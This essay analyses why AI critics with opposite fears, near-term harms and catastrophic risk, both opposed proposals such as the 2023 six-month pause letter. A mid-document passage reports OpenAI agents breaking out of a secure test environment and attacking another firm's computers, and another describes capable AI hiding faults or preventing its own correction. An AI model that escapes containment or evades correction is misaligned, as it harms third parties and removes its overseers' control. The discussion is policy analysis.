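# Why critics who fear AI for opposite reasons end up opposing the same safety proposals

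## Who are the two groups of critics, and what does each fear?

Much of the public criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from two groups who fear different things. Near-term-harm advocates prioritise the harms AI already causes: discrimination, labour exploitation, surveillance, concentrated corporate power and environmental damage. Catastrophic-risk advocates prioritise the chance that very capable AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Although both groups distrust the large AI companies and want governments to regulate them, members of both have repeatedly criticised the same safety proposals since March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

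Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described the two groups to Washington readers as "ethicists" and "doomers". They noted that the labour, racial and environmental harms the first group stresses are familiar concerns of the left, while many in the second group are closer to techno-libertarians or national-security hawks.

### Critics who say AI is overrated

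Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are probably the best-known near-term-harm advocates. With two co-authors they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The title's "parrot" is a system that mimics language without understanding it. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper and a year later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). At its launch, she said that AI had to be "brought back down to earth" because talk of superhuman machines led people to think it inevitable and beyond their control (DAIR, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*). The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, is also in this camp but focuses more on monopoly and state power.

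Bender's scepticism about AI starts with its name. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, whose organisers needed one label for several unrelated research problems. Companies now use it for chess programs, protein-structure predictors, face-matching software and chatbots. She argues that this shared label creates the illusion of a single technology that learns as flexibly as a person. Bender also told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, that is "just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*.

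If the systems are this poor, the danger comes from whoever deploys them, such as an employer who screens applicants with a biased program or a police force that trusts a faulty face match. Warnings of runaway machines then look like advertising. Gebru told the journalist Gil Duran, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), that "magical machine gods don't exist". She described the billionaires' message, that the machine will bring utopia if they build it and apocalypse if anyone else does, as a bid for control.

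### Critics who say nobody will be able to control it

The other fear goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to them. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

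Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. It starts from a problem engineers already see in small systems. Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train a system towards a measurable stand-in, and the system may score well on it while missing the purpose. When a weak system does this, a person notices and corrects it. The good intentions of whoever deploys a system no longer help once it plans better than its supervisors, because it could hide the fault or prevent the correction, and the supervisors might be unable to judge its work in the first place.

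Gebru told Duran about a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk that shows how far apart the two starting points are. Gebru asked why Musk worried about AI as an existential risk when climate change was one. Musk answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. Musk ranked the risks by their worst possible outcome, while Gebru was asking about a harm already under way.

### What the proposals mean

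Four terms recur in the disputes between 2023 and 2026.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level. The 2023 letter set that level at GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

*Licensing* requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. As with a new medicine, an official can refuse permission before anyone has been harmed.

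A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Regulators measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators use training computation as a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is likely to be.

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulated firms shape regulation to their own advantage. In AI, critics usually suspect that burdensome rules help the largest companies, which can afford to comply, and keep smaller rivals out.

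The last of these is more an accusation than a policy, and catastrophic-risk advocates hear it often. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is a good answer to the charge that the fear is a corporate invention, but a much weaker answer to the charge that a given rule would favour large firms, since a rule can do so even if its supporters are sincere.

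### More than two camps

Few people fit either stereotype completely. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the two stereotypes in order to challenge them, but they do find that the groups fundamentally disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally believe that continued development will eventually make such systems possible, while near-term-harm advocates think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is, which rules are proportionate and whether people who talk of extinction can be doing so in good faith.

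Bristow and colleagues find a second difference, in values, that does not follow from the first. One side mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. A person could think loss of control quite likely and still believe that present injustice has the stronger claim. Views also vary on open-source models, the race between countries, and how much say developers have over the outcome, and the left and the right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. Neither stereotype describes the positions of open-source developers, security professionals, investors and people in poorer countries. The usual labels are also misleading. "Near-term-harm advocate" describes what someone prioritizes rather than when they expect harm, since discrimination will not end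 in the near term and an AI that escapes control may do serious harm within a decade.

Counts of research papers partly support this. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorships stayed inside either safety or ethics. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. This measure is loose, since one keyword from the other field is enough, but it does not suggest that the two groups are sealed off from each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model score how 3,555 papers dealt with the opposite field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as trying to join the two sets of problems, and 32 as trying to discredit the other side. Indifference is far more common than hostility, at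 least in academic papers. The quarrels over policy take place in open letters, hearings and podcasts, where a few dozen people can set the tone.

### Build it carefully, or do not build it

The catastrophic-risk side is also divided, in a way that matters more for policy than most of the differences above. Roytburg and Miller find this division already between the side's two founders, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom holds that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, so research on controlling it must come first. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. Bostrom's view therefore leaves room to proceed carefully, with time spent on research improving the odds, while Yudkowsky's implies that a company building superintelligence with today's methods would cause extinction however careful it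 was.

Several AI companies, including one named Safe Superintelligence, belong to the first school. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, because AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Millar (2026) quotes the essay in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* and adds that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. This approach became known as *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), or preparing the means to do so, without the full halt that MIRI wants.

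The label "AI safety" can refer to the head of a frontier company or to someone who wants that company to stop. Advocates focused on near-term harms usually have the company heads in mind when they attack the term. They and the people who want the companies to stop agree that no company should be pursuing superintelligence, though Gebru objects that the companies are chasing a fantasy and Yudkowsky objects that they might succeed.

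### Is AI still overrated in late 2026?

The claim that AI is overrated has fared badly. In mid-2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026). That summer, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That judgement was out of date by the start of December, when *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), by the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman, listed among recent AI results proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for well over a century.

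Chance, in any ordinary sense, does not produce such a proof. A defender of Bender can reply that the system still understands nothing, and that dispute may never end. But policy-makers have little reason to wait for it, because a system that can settle the hardest questions in mathematics is powerful even if it does not understand them. Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy", and both Bender and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, wrote updates on it during the year.

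Theorems do not show that AI will escape control, but an incident in July 2026 is more directly relevant. According to Millar, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in a secure test environment coordinated to break out of it and attacked the computers of another AI firm, Hugging Face. The facts fit two readings. Catastrophic-risk advocates can see an early case of what they predicted, while near-term-harm advocates can see a company that ran a dangerous test badly and let someone else bear the damage.

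The leading sceptics have mostly kept their views. Gebru made her remark about machine gods in November 2026. That same month, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, referred to "AI safety" "grifters". In its notice of *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), AI Now credits Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, with separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to the established methods of risk assessment. Her position is easier to defend, because a critic can demand evidence of that standard without assuming that AI is weak.

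Most of the near-term arguments do not depend on AI working badly. The 2021 parrots paper discussed environmental cost first, then the prejudices that models absorb from huge, poorly documented collections of internet text. Bender and colleagues expected both problems to grow with the size of the models. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute (2025) wrote that the industry's course would disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". It argued that the right question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. The report also called the technology fatally flawed and its business a bubble, but its argument about power does not depend on either claim. If anything, more capable AI would strengthen that argument, because more employers and governments would come to depend on the few firms that sell it. Similarly,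 better face recognition would make surveillance of everyone easier, even though it would spare some people a false match.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) makes a case about racial harm that also does not depend on how well AI works. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 conference papers and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, partly because the study assigned each paper to a single field and put discrimination under ethics. Their evidence from the companies' own safety frameworks does not have this problem. Those frameworks require action when a model comes close to helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, but most have no such trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions,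 at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere.

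## How can people with opposite fears reject the same proposal?

Since 2023, many critics who think AI is badly under-regulated have argued against proposals that would have regulated it more. This is hard to explain if AI policies lie along one line, with no regulation at one end and a ban on new frontier models at the other. A critic who wants the ban should then prefer a weak law to no law, because the weak law is closer to a ban, and only people near the lax end should want the weak law to fail.

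One possible reason is that passing a weak law makes a strong one less likely later. Legislators who have just voted on AI may think the issue is settled, and companies can answer each new complaint by pointing to the law they already obey. An advocate who expects this may oppose the weak law to preserve demand for a strong one.

Critics may also reject a proposal because they think it rests on a false premise, rather than because it is too lax or too strict. Suppose a rule lets a company release a model once tests show that people can control it. A near-term-harm advocate who considers uncontrollable AI a fantasy would expect officials to spend years on the wrong tests. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would see the rule as a permit for what they want to stop. Making the tests somewhat stricter would not satisfy either critic.

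Critics may also object to who else supports a proposal. When the head of an AI company asks for regulation, an advocate who endorses the request helps that person look responsible, and may later find it harder to argue that the government should break up the company, even if the proposal itself is harmless. A critic with this worry will often decline to endorse a proposal but not try to stop it. Calling a proposal too weak doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it, since advocates regularly say that about bills they support.

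### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the first of these reasons can decide whether someone supports a proposal. A catastrophic-risk advocate values a strong law at 100 and thinks it has a 10% chance of passing if everyone waits, so waiting is worth 10. A weak law, worth 5, could pass now. If passing it would cut the strong law's chance to 4%, the advocate would get 5 now and an expected 4 later, for a total of 9. That is less than 10, so the advocate opposes the weak law. If the chance would fall only to 8%, the total is 13 and the advocate supports it.

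In general, the advocate should support the weak law if it is worth more than the strong law's value multiplied by the drop in the strong law's chance of passing. With these numbers, the two are equal when that chance falls to 5%. Nobody can reliably tell whether it would fall to 4% or 8%, so two people can agree completely about AI and about what each law would achieve, yet take opposite sides on a bill because they disagree about how legislators will behave afterwards.

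The result also depends heavily on the stakes. An advocate who values the strong law at 1,000, perhaps because it might prevent human extinction, should oppose the same weak law if it lowers the strong law's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. But a weak law might raise that chance, for example by creating an agency whose staff learn how to inspect AI companies. Then even someone who thought the weak law useless in itself would have reason to support it.

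A near-term-harm advocate might instead weigh only the law's own effects, without forecasting later laws. Suppose the weak law requires audits of large models, which this advocate values at +3, but the cost of compliance entrenches the largest firms, which the advocate values at -5. The total is -2, so the advocate opposes the law. If legislators add liability for harm and protections for workers, together worth +4, the total rises to +2 and the advocate supports it.

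Amendments could win over the first advocate too. In the 4% case, they would only have to raise the weak law's value from 5 to above 6. But worker protections might not make the law any more valuable to someone worried about extinction, so the bill's sponsors may have to offer each group something different. Amendments also wouldn't do much to persuade a critic who thinks the danger the audits would check for is imaginary, or one who won't appear beside the bill's corporate supporters on any terms.

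### Votes against the middle

Political scientists see a similar pattern in legislatures. They often use votes to place politicians on a left-right scale, and the standard methods assume that support for a bill only rises, or only falls, from one end of the scale to the other. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) point out in *Ends Against the Middle* that this assumption fails when both extremes respond the same way for conflicting reasons. Two people may disagree with a survey statement from opposite directions, and a liberal and a conservative justice may dissent from the same Supreme Court decision on contradictory grounds. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is on the left of the Democratic Party, has looked like a moderate on some of these scales because she sometimes joined Republicans in voting against Democratic bills. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model lets support peak in the middle of the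 scale and fall on both sides.

In effect, the model drops the assumption behind the puzzle, which is that voters will accept any bill that improves on present law. Voters instead judge a bill by how close it is to what they want, and may reject an improvement that is still too far away. Those who reject it can form a counter-coalition, an alliance that exists to defeat a proposal and may share no alternative. If its members are on opposite sides of the bill, any amendment that pleases one side moves the bill further from the other, so little holds them together after the vote.

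This describes a pattern of votes but does not explain it. The extremes might be bargaining for a better bill, refusing on principle or pleasing their own supporters. The pattern also fits AI policy imperfectly, because both groups of critics want more regulation than now exists, and the true opposite end is the investors and developers who want hardly any new rules. Near-term-harm advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates disagree instead about which harms the law should address. They have more room to agree than real opposites do, because a single bill can be strengthened on both discrimination and loss of control.

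### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle studied the reverse case, in which people with different motives support the same rule. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

Yandle's explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) begins with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. In his account, Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition. Both groups gained, and regulators got a rule that was easy to administer.

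Yandle returned to the idea in 1999 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to back it, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The bootleggers mostly care about the details of the regulation. For instance, they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition but just as much drinking.

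Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers to remove pollution from its smoke, even if it burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States. Mining companies in the west, whose coal was cleaner, lost their advantage, and electricity customers paid for the equipment. A limit on emissions could have served the same environmental goal with different winners, because it would have let plants choose cleaner coal instead.

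On this theory, an alliance forms when a rule has a moral case and also restrains somebody's competitors, and it lasts as long as both sides keep benefiting. Yandle says the things that can break it up include new technology, unexpected changes in costs, and information that shows the public how little it gains. AT&T's protected telephone monopoly, for example, became less attractive to the company once microwave and satellite links opened up businesses that the old rules barred it from entering.

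The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the theory into the AI debate in June 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. His bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which legislators presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger. The following month, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could follow.

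Andreessen's argument only partly follows Yandle's theory. Yandle's Baptists get the Sunday closing they want, while Andreessen sees his as mostly dupes. Andreessen also counts AI ethicists and safety researchers as probable bootleggers if their employers or funders pay them to warn about AI. But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, whereas a university researcher earns the same salary whether or not a licensing law passes, though a long public alarm may well help with grants. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology start-ups that expect to do better without such rules. He does accept that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer.

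The warning about cartels is still worth taking seriously, and many near-term-harm advocates share it, but they usually conclude that the law should put the burden on the largest firms or reduce their power directly. Andreessen Horowitz's later position shows how little else the firm has in common with these advocates. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) repeated the charge about Baptists and bootleggers on the firm's behalf and asked for rules on how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. A campaigner against biased hiring software might agree with that request, but McCune also objected to California's AB 1018, a bill that would regulate the use of automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing.

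### What a lasting coalition shares

Yandle's alliances depend on benefits to their members. Paul Sabatier, the political scientist who introduced the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, thought that shared beliefs hold lasting alliances together. He studied disputes that last ten years or more, and he counted researchers, journalists and officials as participants along with lobbyists.

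Sabatier sorted their beliefs into three layers. The deepest layer contains general values, such as the relative weight of liberty and equality, which people hardly ever change. The middle layer contains policy-core beliefs about how serious a problem is, what causes it, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. The outer layer contains secondary beliefs about details, such as an agency's budget or the exact form of a rule. Members of a coalition agree about most of the policy core and bargain over the details. When core beliefs are in dispute, Sabatier expected allies and opponents to stay much the same for about a decade. An alliance that rests only on a temporary common interest should be much less stable.

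It is hard to say whether the critics of AI count as one coalition or two under the framework. Both groups think that governments must restrain the companies, but they disagree about which problem is most serious, and both of these are policy-core beliefs. They will most likely cooperate repeatedly on particular measures without merging. This is a loose prediction, and the dispute since the 2023 letter has lasted less than four years, much less than the period Sabatier had in mind.

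He and his colleagues also described a "devil shift", in which people in a bitter dispute see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Over time, this would worsen the problem of lending credibility to distrusted allies. A near-term-harm advocate who has spent years arguing with company heads about extinction may start to see every warning of extinction as company propaganda, including warnings from people who want to shut the companies down.

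### Looking for work that both sides want

Researchers were trying to end the quarrel well before 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing people instead into "societalists," who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists," who want to develop it for its own sake. People worried about biased sentencing software and people worried about superintelligence would then be on the same side, against researchers who thought the effects of their work were not their responsibility.

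Baum suggested that the new faction could encourage AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, study technical problems shared by weak and strong systems, and develop policies that would remain useful as AI changed. For the technical work, he pointed to a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, reported that both factions had praised it. Baum also argued that policy work on current AI would train lawyers and bring technical experts into government, where they would be available when more powerful systems arrived.

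As Baum says, none of this requires anyone to compromise, so it is a good place to start. But it doesn't help with a law that gives one group the audits it wants and leaves the other facing a stronger monopoly. Baum also recommended emphasising near-term issues because AI researchers are easier to persuade about them, and some of those researchers might later come to care about the long term. A near-term-harm advocate could reasonably read this as a plan to recruit people away from their cause.

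Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, appealed to what each side could gain. They argued that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to present problems, because today's policies, research directions and working relationships may shape what happens later. People who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning. The second argument is probably less persuasive, since forecasts of superhuman AI are of little use to someone who thinks such AI is not coming.

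In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) attributed part of the trouble to vocabulary. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" combined four different questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Once a researcher separates these questions, some issues no longer belong to either camp. For example, a biased algorithm already in use is a current system, but the inequality it causes could be lasting and even irreversible.

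Prunkl and Whittlestone showed how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and how practical it was to work on the problem now. They recommended that researchers say exactly what they mean by these terms, state the assumptions behind their priorities and try to understand other people's.

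These proposals came mostly from people at institutes that studied extreme risks. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Prunkl at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for its work on such risks. They also wrote mainly for researchers, who can collaborate on a paper without deciding which company to trust.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

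In the mid-1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges can agree that one party should win even if they hold different views of the constitution. People can support protecting an endangered species because they think it has a right to exist, because other species depend on it, or because it might one day yield a medicine. Sunstein thought leaving the theory unstated was often useful, because it lets a divided society make decisions and spares the losing side from being told that its deepest beliefs are wrong.

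*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that people with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views of what matters most. For example, both groups could support a requirement to report serious AI accidents. One would read the reports for evidence of discrimination or injury, and the other for early signs that a system was escaping control.

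Such alliances should form most easily around concrete measures, and last until a case comes up where the groups' different reasons lead them to different conclusions. They might disagree about accident reports as soon as an official had to define "serious". If the budget covered only one kind of investigation, each group would want the kind that fit its own concerns. Stix and Maas recognise that these agreements can be brittle and vague, and may serve only as a stopgap.

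Prunkl and Whittlestone want people to spell out the assumptions that an incompletely theorized agreement leaves unspoken. Both approaches can be right, because researchers deciding what to study need to know where they disagree, whereas legislators only need enough votes. Leaving reasons unspoken is harder in a public campaign. A law can work without a stated reason, but people who write open letters have to persuade strangers, so they nearly always say why they want something. Someone who would welcome the request may then refuse to sign because of the reason given.

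## Why did both sides criticise the 2023 call for a six-month pause?

The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in a letter dated 22 March 2023 and released a week later, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. People with quite different worries about AI might have wanted a pause, but much of the criticism was about the institute's long explanation of why it wanted one.

### What the institute asked for

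The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, but the institute did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Most AI research could continue during the pause, while the labs and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

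The institute asked whether we ought to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, to build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilization. It argued that unelected technology executives must not make these decisions. It also cited OpenAI's own suggestion that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and wrote that "that point is now".

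Further down, the letter listed lasting measures: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Critics focused on AI's near-term harms could have supported most of these.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the launch, and 31,810 eventually did. A few of the early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

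### The reply from the first footnote

The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work cited in the footnote to that claim is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply to the letter on 31 March.

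Some researchers whose work the letter cited, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, agreed with a number of its recommendations, such as watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and deceive people into thinking that a sentient being produced the text. If they are right, the letter's wording did some harm whether or not a pause followed.

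Gebru was angrier about the footnote. One of the paper's main points, she wrote, was that claiming language models have human-competitive intelligence is itself among the biggest harms. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she asked, as quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that a citation only meant "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This did not address Gebru's complaint, which was about that very sentence. The institute could have cited the paper for the plainer claim that language models can do serious damage.

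Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work was cited in the same footnote, had a milder objection. She argued in her paper that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those dangers worse. She doesn't fit neatly into either camp of critics, because she took existential risk seriously but thought the institute was wrong about how AI might lead to it.

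The four listed three harms that they said deserved attention instead, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the list: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few people, synthetic media spreads prejudice and makes information less reliable, and power is becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. They attributed the institute's different priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

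They also rejected the institute's assumption that society would have to adapt to whatever AI brought. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", but the result of decisions that companies made for profit. This probably best explains why people who disliked the race did not welcome a proposal to interrupt it, since the same companies would have gone back to deciding what to build after six months.

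None of these criticisms is an argument for continuing the training. Bender thought the rush towards ever larger models was a bad idea, though she advised policymakers to ignore the letter. She and her co-authors rejected the case for the pause, and the people making it, much more clearly than they rejected the pause itself.

Other critics concerned with near-term harms objected to what the letter left out. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres complained that it did not mention social justice or harm that OpenAI had already done, such as the very low wages of the Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

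The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that it did care about discrimination, labour and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. That may well be true, but the FAQs were not part of the letter that people signed. In the letter itself, the institute presented propaganda and job losses as possibilities, and it could easily have added a sentence about people whom AI had already hurt.

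### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"?

Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also raised a practical objection, telling Reuters it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. A lab can't obey such a limit, and an inspector can't enforce it, without some way to tell how powerful a system will be before it is trained.

The institute answered that the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but it did not name one. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could only have estimated the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Mitchell, who had little else in common with Altman on the subject, also thought the letter promoted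 priorities that suited the institute's supporters.

### Regulating AI like a product

The most detailed criticism came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks, but thought the institute had picked the wrong version of each.

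On misinformation, the Future of Life Institute feared that propagandists would automate their work. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that propagandists find it harder to get people to read falsehoods than to write them. They worried more about ordinary users who trust plausible but wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On work, they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies long before it abolished all jobs, citing firms that trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it. On safety, they pointed out that users had already got chatbots to leak confidential details, and that attackers might soon hijack AI assistants with access to people's data.

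A pause on new models would not address any of these, because the institute had expressly exempted existing systems. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to apply product-safety and consumer-protection law to each use of AI, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

They also argued that governments could not contain AI as they contain nuclear weapons, because language models are far cheaper to build, many people know how to build them, and a compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against a permanent limit at a fixed level of capability, since falling costs would let more and more developers reach that level. It is weaker against the proposal itself, which would have paused only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and only for six months. Only a handful of companies could have trained such a system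 in that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor accused the institute of taking OpenAI's test results at face value and depicting the systems as much more powerful than they were. The charge was reasonable in March 2023, but it has become much less convincing. By late 2026, AI models were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and "human-competitive" looked more like an understatement. This doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's points about artists and underpaid workers.

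In a tweet that Techdirt quotes, Narayanan called the distant dangers "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He and Kapoor made the same accusation in their article, without giving figures to show that any attention or money had moved.

### Why Yudkowsky would not sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky also declined to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. In an essay TIME published on the day the letter came out, he wrote that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He added that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed.

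Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would make little difference. He expected a superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, and he thought the work of making one safe could very reasonably take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years between the first ideas about AI and the systems of 2023. On his view, researchers would also have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

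He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that do the training) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computation anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

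Some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for the use of nuclear weapons. Two days later he added a note explaining that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, whose owner might threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

He called the pause too weak and declined to endorse it, but never argued against it. He worried that people would think a six-month pause was enough. Friends had told him that outsiders who heard about the risk of extinction often said that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He thought people that sensible deserved to hear the truth, "and not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". This is slightly unfair to the institute, which said in its FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help to build political will.

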